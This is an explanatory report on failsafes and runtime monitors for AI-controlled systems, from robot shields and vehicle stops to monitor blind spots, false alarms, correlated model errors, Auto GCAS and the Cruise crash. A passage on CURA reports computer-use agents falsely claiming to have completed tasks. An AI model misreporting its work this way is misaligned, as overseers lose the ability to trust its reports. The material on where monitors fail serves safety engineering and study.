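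Shielding is a similar idea, common in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as constraining the advanced controller without necessarily replacing it. Suppose a warehouse robot must never enter an occupied square or run out of power away from its charger. Its shield blocks any move into an occupied square and any move that would leave the robot without enough power to return to its charger. Developers can also use a shield during training, so that the model doesn't cause accidents while it learns.

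### Staying safe and reaching a stop

A filter keeps a system within its safe set but doesn't bring it to rest. The car in the example could drive for hours with a filter correcting its commands. This is useful if the AI occasionally makes a bad decision, but it isn't enough if the cameras have failed, because the filter no longer receives the positions of obstacles. The car then needs to reach a minimal risk condition, the safe state of an automated vehicle, which usually means stopping in a suitable place.

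Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction between filters, which preserve the task, and failsafes, which end it. A vehicle may need both a filter to handle routine errors and a failsafe to take over when the filter's assumptions no longer hold.

Ending the task is harder for machines that cannot simply stop. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fixed-wing aircraft can circle over a clear area and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The machine can do this for some time, though perhaps not indefinitely. In one of their examples, a spacecraft must keep its distance from another without running out of fuel. They treat the remaining fuel as part of the spacecraft's state, so the calculation covers both fuel and distance. They then look for positions and orbits that the spacecraft can maintain without firing its thrusters.

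The whole route to the safe state must also be safe. For example, a car may only be able to stop on the hard shoulder by crossing a lane of traffic. The monitor therefore has to check the whole manoeuvre, not only where it ends.

### Objections to runtime assurance

One objection is that these systems are too cautious. Methods for calculating a recoverable set in advance often find only part of it, so the monitor may take over when there is no danger. Such false trips reduce the benefit of using AI and can teach people to override the failsafe, as happened with the Therac-25.

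One solution is to have more than one backup. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may still have room to steer into an empty lane, so a backup that can do this gives the AI more freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) built a system for mobile robots that chooses between several backup controllers and works out the safe region for the current situation while the robot is moving. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than 10% of the control cycle. This suggests that a less cautious monitor need not be slow, at least for a robot following a path.

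Another solution is to plan ahead. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a car that might cut in on a motorway. A system that only reacts may have to make a cautious stop once the other car moves across, but one that plans for both possibilities can follow a path that suits either until it is clear what the other driver is doing.

A second objection is that recoverable sets are too hard to compute. The car needs only two numbers, its speed and the gap, but a walking robot or an aircraft needs many more, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the monitor doesn't always need the whole set. It can simulate the backup from the current state and check that the system would reach a known safe state without breaking any rules on the way. This calculation is usually manageable, though the forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. Researchers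 are also trying to speed up the filters. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), for example, offers a closed-form solution for one type of filter, a formula that gives the answer directly.

The most serious objection is that there may be no verified backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the backup only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the same job as the AI. A backup that can brake is much easier to build than one that can drive across a city. In some planning tasks, conventional software can serve as the backup. *GURU* (2026) combines learned agents with validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms, and uses a rules engine to decide between them.

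This approach works only if a simple action is known to be safe. Braking isn't always safe in fast traffic, and there may be no simple substitute for a model that interprets an unusual scene. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers typically handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on testing to handle unfamiliar situations and errors of meaning. The case for runtime assurance is therefore strongest for machines whose movements engineers can predict, and weaker for software agents based on language models, whose actions are harder to describe in equations.

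### Choosing a fallback

The best fallback depends on how quickly it has to act and how much of the AI's work has to continue. A simpler controller can take over within one control cycle, so it is the natural choice for vehicles and aircraft. But it may use the same sensors, power supply and brakes as the AI, and a fault in any of these could disable both.

Conventional automation means the control logic that would run the process without AI. In a water treatment plant, for example, an AI might adjust the dose of a chemical according to dozens of measurements, while the fallback adds a fixed amount for each litre of water. The fallback uses more of the chemical, but operators understand it well. It still needs maintenance, because if the plant replaces a pump and nobody updates its settings, the fallback may give the wrong dose when it takes over.

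A person can handle situations that no designer anticipated, but needs time to notice and understand the problem. At 20 m/s a car travels 100 m in five seconds, more than twice the 47 m limit in the worked example, so a person cannot be the only fallback for that car. A better design has an automatic fallback act first and bring the system to a state that lasts long enough for a person to take over.

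### Guidance on AI in industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is guidance for organisations that use AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical processes such as water treatment or power generation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

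The agencies ask these organisations to make sure every process involving AI has a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. The organisations should also set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The guidance gives no numbers for these thresholds and notes that each sector has its own safety states and procedures.

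Adding AI to a plant also creates new ways for the plant to fail. The agencies therefore want organisations to include AI failures in their existing safety procedures and emergency plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Organisations that buy equipment with built-in AI should agree with the supplier on when the AI features can be switched off, and the operator should control the switch.

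The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. An AI that only gives advice needs a simpler failsafe. In the agencies' fictional example, a model predicts when a generator will fail. They identify a risk that the organisation might replace equipment too early, which staff can prevent by ignoring the advice.

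The guidance is voluntary, so it shows what the agencies consider good practice and not what plants actually do.

### Manual fallbacks that nobody has practised

CISA and its partners, like the FDA, warn that people who rely on automation can lose their manual skills. This is a problem for any organisation whose fallback is manual control, because its operators get less practice the better the AI works.

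Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that an AI system at a bank or other financial firm can be accurate, fair and well documented and still be a serious weakness if the firm has "no rehearsed path to continue operating" without it. Shelby is mainly concerned that a firm may depend on a single outside supplier, which could change its model or stop providing it.

A manual fallback depends on the number of staff as much as on their skill. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide 5,000 loan applications a day and keeps ten employees who can each decide 30 a day. If the AI fails, the employees can handle 300 applications a day, or 6% of the total, so most customers will have to wait despite the fallback.

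A manual fallback that has no staff, or that nobody has practised, should not count as a control. For comparison, even the lowest safety integrity level used in chemical plants requires a safety system to work at least nine out of ten times it is needed. An organisation that has never tried running without its AI has no evidence that its fallback would be that reliable. Regular drills would provide some evidence. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, separate temperature sensors or what they can see and hear.

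Someone also has to be responsible for acting. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that organisations should give AI more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action decided in advance and a named person to report problems to. This would rule out the common plan for "the team" to step in if the AI "behaves unexpectedly".

### IEEE 7009-2024

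IEEE 7009-2024 is a technical standard for failsafe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using these mechanisms. It is meant for developers, users and regulators. IEEE authorised the project in June 2017 and published the standard in July 2024.

The IEEE P7009 standard grew out of an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. During its development, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* that autonomous systems can fail because their surroundings change, their internal model of those surroundings is inadequate or their parts wear out. They tried the approach on two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one.

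*IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* introduces the research behind the standard and describes the standard as a framework based on requirements. Wallace, who wrote the introduction, chairs the group that wrote the standard. The standard is free to read, and the group has published a list of 505 related sources, although Wallace cautions that being on the list does not necessarily mean a source influenced the standard. When Wallace wrote the introduction, the group was also working on an extension, and its literature search for the extension included terms such as "accident", "near miss" and "learn from incident".

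## How can a system tell that its AI has failed?

A broken wire turns a railway signal to "stop", but a learned model can fail without any such sign. If a camera model misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as the correct output for an empty road. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls this a silent failure.

The runtime monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs of failure. Engineers use several kinds, and each of them misses some failures.

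### Signs of failure

The simplest monitors check whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It checks, for example, that the aircraft is within three nautical miles of the runway and isn't banking by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can verify rules like these fairly easily. But this monitor uses only the aircraft's position and angle, so it would accept a blurred image.

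Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the model's training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each training image, including its brightness and the number of edges in it. Their detector rejects a new image if any of these properties has an extreme value, such as one in the outermost 1% of the training range. This can catch fog or camera noise, but not an unfamiliar object in an image of ordinary brightness. More complex detectors compare the content of images. None of these detectors are designed to find the mistakes a model makes on familiar inputs, and they also reject some unfamiliar inputs that the model would handle correctly.

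Many models give a confidence score with each answer, and a monitor can reject answers with low scores. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that answers with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. A calibrated model still gets about 10 of every 1,000 such answers wrong, and the monitor can't use the scores to distinguish them from the 990 correct ones. The scores can also stop matching how often the model is right when conditions change.

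A system can also give the same input to a second model. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both made the same mistake.

Plausibility checks compare the model's answers with what is physically possible. For instance, a pedestrian cannot vanish between two video frames, and a runway cannot be wider than it is long. These checks miss wrong answers that are plausible, such as reading a 60 speed limit sign as 80. Writing the checks also takes expert knowledge, and a check written for runways does not work for road signs.

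Finally, a monitor can check the results of the AI's actions. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot washing a cup. A closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot is holding the cup, and finishing the washing motions doesn't prove that the cup is clean, so the monitor has to measure cleanliness separately. Such a check works whatever caused the error, like the circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 to measure the radiation itself. However, it misses any effect that nobody measures, and it comes too late if the harm is immediate.

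Because every method has gaps, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that monitors should watch the sensors, the surroundings, the flow of data, and the model's speed and answers.

### Allowing the model to abstain

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) explains the two numbers that describe such a system: coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those cases.

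Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong. If it abstains on the 200 it is least sure about, it might make only 16 mistakes on the other 800. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is then 80%, and its error rate on those cases is 2%, compared with 10% on all 1,000.

The error rate on the cases a model answers and the share of cases it answers mean little without each other, because a developer could achieve a very low error rate by letting the model answer only the ten easiest cases. Statisticians have methods for choosing a threshold for when the model answers, so that the error rate on those cases stays below a target with a stated probability. Tan notes that these guarantees depend on how the test cases were sampled and apply only to the model configuration that was tested.

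Abstaining is only as safe as the fallback, which in the X-ray example is a radiologist who would have to read 200 images, including most of the hard ones.

### Recent tests of monitors

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well monitors predict when a widely used object detector, YOLOv8, will miss a person. Their test set had 2,693 photographs showing 10,777 people. They counted a photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Each monitor could reject photographs it predicted to be unsafe, and the researchers set its threshold so that it would reject 5% of the safe photographs in a separate set. They repeated the test on unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

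| Monitor | People found in accepted photographs | People found in accepted unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three out-of-distribution detectors | 65.1% to 65.5% | 29.8% to 32.8% |
| Classifier using a general vision model | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Failure predictor combining both models | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The out-of-distribution detectors hardly helped with ordinary photographs. Given one safe and one unsafe photograph, they would rank the unsafe one as more suspicious only 52.5% to 54.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The detector's mistakes on these photographs had little to do with how unusual the photographs were.

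The best monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general vision model. Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on examples of the detector's own failures, which the out-of-distribution detectors didn't have. The classifier also had these examples but reached only 69.1%, so the examples explain only part of the improvement.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that their monitor achieves about 85% on both familiar and new kinds of image, but their own results give an average of 34.2% on the new ones. Much of this drop is due to the object detector, which, without a monitor, found only 29.1% of the people in those images. Still, a monitor that accepts images in which the detector misses two-thirds of the people would not make the detector safe to use on them.

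Monitors for AI agents have a similar weakness. *CURA* (2026) tested alarms for agents that operate a computer. The alarms caught 61% of the failures on tasks that involved several applications but only 22% on browser tasks. They worked best when an agent kept trying without making progress. The failures they missed were usually quick ones in which the agent confidently claimed to have finished a task it had not completed. *CURA* suggests checking such claims separately.

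An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots and estimated the last moment when an intervention would still help. For one of the two interventions it tried, every monitor raised the alarm too late in more than half of the episodes where the alarm could be compared with that moment. A monitor can therefore score well for detecting failures and still be of little use as a failsafe.

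### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false trips if dangerous decisions are rare. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor trips on 99% of the dangerous decisions and 1% of the safe ones. The monitor will trip on 99 dangerous decisions and 9,999 safe ones.

| | Monitor trips | Monitor does not trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
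| Dangerous decisions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe decisions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Over a million decisions, the monitor trips 10,098 times, and only 99 of those trips, or about 1 in 100, are real. If it checked a car's AI every half-second, it would reach a million decisions in less than six days and trip about once every 50 seconds.

Catching the last dangerous decision would barely change this ratio, because nearly all the trips come from safe decisions. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help much more. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 100 false trips, and about half of all trips would be real.

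But a lower false-alarm rate usually means missing more failures. *RAPT* (2026) tested monitors for humanoid robots with a limit of 0.5% on false alarms. Several monitors that were reasonably good overall at telling normal from abnormal behaviour became much less sensitive under this limit. Even at 0.5%, only about 1 trip in 50 in the example above would be a real failure.

The false-alarm rate in use can also be much higher than the one the designers chose. *RESCUE* found that a robot monitor set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5%. At that rate, the monitor in the example would trip on about 265,000 safe decisions.

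False trips teach people to dismiss alarms without looking. Spending two minutes on each of the 10,098 trips would take a person about 337 hours. Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time but would let every dangerous decision through. The Therac-25 operators had learned the same habit when they pressed the key to proceed.

A monitor with many false trips encourages people to ignore it or switch it off even when it could help them, which psychologists call disuse. A monitor that almost never trips may encourage over-reliance, or misuse, which the FDA warns about in users of automated medical devices. Tan cites research showing that both beginners and experts can become complacent, and that training alone doesn't prevent this.

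The harm from a false trip depends on what the failsafe does. Brief, unnecessary corrections to a robot's path may do almost no harm, so designers can accept many of them. Needlessly stopping a factory or waking a doctor is disruptive, so staff will soon ask someone to raise the threshold or disconnect the monitor.

A second check could reduce false trips. If another equally accurate monitor examined all 10,098 trips, it would confirm about 98 caused by dangerous decisions and 100 caused by safe ones, so about half of the confirmed trips would be real. This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently.

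### Whether separate programs fail independently

Software engineers made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs.

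Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times if they had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

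Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small program, and that N-version programming might still be useful. They claimed that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misstated what they had done.

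*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the roughly 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs used the wrong circle in the same geometry problem, even when different tools had written them in different languages.

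Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures on the million inputs from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But more than half of all the failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times, and voting is good at removing an error that only one program makes. Voting could not remove the shared geometry mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

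A larger study also found that voting gave a limited benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 language models attempt 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of the improvement expected from programs that failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

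### Errors that AI models share

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

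Any two test-takers would probably show some of this agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different companies. Choosing the two best models may therefore provide less protection than it seems.

Researchers have found the same pattern in other fields. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

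A failsafe doesn't need a vote if it has a safe state to go to. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Such a system misses an error only if both programs make the same one.

Shared errors weaken this kind of check as well. Suppose a second AI model is wrong on 10% of cases overall. If its errors were independent of the first model's and spread evenly among three wrong answers, it would repeat about 3% of the first model's mistakes. Now suppose the same cases are hard for both models, so the second is wrong on half of the cases the first gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures, it repeats 30% of the first model's mistakes. The check would then miss about nine times as many errors as a designer who assumed independence would expect.

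Errors shared by two AI models limit the value of the second model, much as common-cause failures limit the value of a second valve in a chemical plant. A second model is still useful if it catches 70% of the errors, but a check that works differently may add more. For example, a radar that measures distance directly is unlikely to repeat a camera model's mistake about a shadow. Knight and Leveson recommended that software engineers study shared failures and design against them, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance to make programs different.

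### How much testing a claim needs

A developer who claims that a monitor rarely misses a dangerous case needs enough tests to support the claim. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is *p*. The probability that it catches *n* independent demands in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect test result would be less than 5% likely. For large *n*, the bound is approximately:

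*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 demands without a miss. If one miss occurs, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

These have to be real demands, not ordinary decisions. In the earlier example, only 1 decision in 10,000 was dangerous, so waiting for demands to occur naturally would make the test very long.

| Claimed miss rate | Demands needed, with no misses | Decisions needed to produce them |
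|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 million |

Many published tests are far smaller than this. *CURA*'s result for tasks with several applications is based on 28 failures. Even if the alarms had caught all 28, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been about 10%.

Developers can create demands much faster by using a simulator or introducing faults on purpose. But the results then apply only to the faults somebody thought of, and a simulation may differ from the real world.

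For the most demanding uses, testing a system long enough to measure its reliability is impractical. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. To see a single failure, testers would have to run one copy for over a million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

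Butler and Finelli also explain why running several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second for an hour and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. Without this assumption, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. To show that the versions are independent enough, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, but these joint failures must be as rare as the system failures the testers are trying to rule out.

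### When conditions change

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the monitor will handle in use, but neither assumption can be relied on for AI.

Test cases that look separate may be almost the same. Dario and colleagues had 2,212 test images of only 79 runways. Suppose each image had contained a dangerous case and a monitor had caught them all. Treating each image as a separate test gives an upper bound of about 0.14% on the miss rate. If the monitor's success depends mainly on the runway, there are effectively only 79 tests, and the bound is nearly 4%.

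The mix of cases also changes. Suppose a car's monitor catches all 30,000 demands in a test, 300 of them in snow. The test supports a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for the same mix of weather, but only 1 in 100 for snow. In a month when half of the demands occur in snow, the true miss rate could be around 1 in 200, or 50 times the original claim, and still be consistent with the test.

The false-alarm rate can change in the same way. *CURA* found that the monitor's rate tripled when the agents worked under new conditions, although its signals still carried some information. Developers can reset the threshold, but only after they notice the change and collect new examples with known outcomes. Past results are even less useful when an attacker looks for cases that the monitor misses.

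A new version of a model may fail on different cases from the old one, so earlier tests of the monitor may no longer apply. A company that released a new version every month would need to test the monitor on about 30,000 new failures each month to keep supporting a claim that it misses at most 1 in 10,000.

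## How have failsafes worked in aircraft and driverless cars?

The US Air Force uses a failsafe that takes control of a fighter jet for a few seconds to keep it from hitting the ground. The usual failsafe in a driverless car is to stop. The aircraft system has a good record, but stopping has caused problems in San Francisco.

### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths in the F-16, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that pulls the aircraft up before it crashes.

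Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller. During a flight, the software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, rolling upright and then pulling up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground by a small margin. Once that margin runs out, the software takes over, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

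For example, suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s (900 km/h). Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, so about 4 g is left to bend the aircraft's path upwards. The path is then part of a circle with this radius:

250² ÷ (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 m

While levelling out, the aircraft loses this much height:

1,600 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 m

If the aircraft must first roll upright for 1.5 seconds, it loses another 265 m. The recovery must therefore begin at least 735 m above the ground, and it takes about six and a half seconds. Starting one second late would leave the aircraft 177 m too low.

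The engineers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would soon lose their trust.

Auto GCAS limits false trips by waiting until the last moment. A pilot who intends to pull out of a dive has usually started by then, so a pilot who hasn't probably needs help. If the system in the example acted two seconds earlier, it would take over at about 1,090 m and interrupt dives that the pilot had under control. But waiting leaves little room for error in the map or the predicted path.

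The pilot can override Auto GCAS, but it needs no action from the pilot, as Defence Blog explains. It can therefore act even when the pilot is unconscious. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee from an allied country who passed out under high g-forces in an F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the system detected that a crash was imminent, took control and rolled the aircraft upright.

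AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is undated, so it may not include the most recent cases.

These counts are unusually direct evidence that a failsafe works, because each recovery began when the aircraft was moments from a crash. A few of the pilots might have recovered in time without help, but only if they had reacted almost immediately. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes is weaker evidence, because it is an estimate and AFRL helped develop the system.

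Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research on the system by the company, AFRL and NASA, with flight tests on an F-16D beginning in 2009. The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014, and it was added to the F-35 in 2019.

### Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A

Auto GCAS is conventional software that protects a human pilot. Engineers have tried a similar approach with machine-learned pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test flight software. AI agents have flown it since December 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023, the agents flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

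The X-62A keeps experimental software separate from the systems it needs to fly. Conventional software checks the aircraft's condition against preset limits and disconnects the experimental software if the aircraft exceeds them. Safety pilots on board can also disconnect the experimental software and fly the aircraft themselves. DARPA said the pilots did not need to do so during the dogfights.

This is encouraging, but it isn't enough to show that the agents are reliable. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if the safety pilots had not needed to intervene on any of them, the true intervention rate could still be as high as about 13% of flights, using the same 95% bound as for monitors. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of software during those months, so the flights did not all test the same system.

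Civil aviation regulators plan to introduce learned components gradually. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in use. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first rules for AI in aviation. The proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later.

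### The minimal risk condition in practice

An F-16 pilot who is still conscious can take over again after a recovery, but a robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to bring it to a minimal risk condition. Zheng and colleagues note that this applies to cars at Level 4 and above on the scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body. At lower levels, a person in the car is expected to take over.

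The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A car stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on may meet the definition while blocking a fire engine.

A driverless car company has to decide where its cars should stop after each type of fault. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, divided faults into five levels, according to an investigation report it filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

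| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the day's work |
| 2 | Fault in a safety system, but the car can still drive | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return for repair |
| 3 | Driving ability is degraded | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system has failed | Use the backup system to slow gradually and steer away from places such as junctions |
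| 5 | The main driving system has failed completely | Stop quickly in the current lane |

A more serious fault leaves a driverless car with fewer places to stop. It can reach the side of the road with a fairly minor fault, but after a total failure it stops where it is. At levels 3 and 4, a field team then has to collect the car, so people are still part of the failsafe even though nobody is driving.

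People can also help remotely. According to Koopman, as reported by Fortune (2025), driverless cars generally stop and ask remote staff for help when they are unsure what to do. This works if the car detects that it needs help, the connection works, and someone answers soon enough.

### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

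Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened from the robotaxi's data. Koopman combined this timeline with other details from the investigation.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts sending commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
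| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but they could not have prevented the dragging because the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off.

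The failsafe had triggered the wrong response. Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after some collisions and to pull over after others. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors detected little more than her raised leg. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact, and directed the car to pull over.

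A second error made this worse. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop after a side impact. But its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software treated its position as unacceptable and kept going.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. The car worked as designed, but the design could not handle this situation. A monitor that checked only for broken parts would not have prevented the pull-over.

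A simpler check limited the harm. With the pedestrian trapped underneath, one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software had not recognised that a person was there, but it treated the difference as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that without this check, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman points to Exponent's own calculation that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet requires a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² if the brakes act instantly, or about 7.5 m/s² after a quarter-second delay. The second figure is close to the limit for a car on a dry road,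 so the robotaxi would have had to react almost immediately. Koopman also argues that it should have slowed earlier instead of accelerating while she was crossing its lane.

There is less disagreement about the dragging. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman recommends that a driverless car stay still after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who may be underneath the car.

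Cruise said in its recall notice, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), that the defect affected all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 10 million miles a month would have one every one to ten months. Cruise updated the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one.

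California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. The department said that Cruise had not told it about the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials, but that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead the officials. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that the investigation presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

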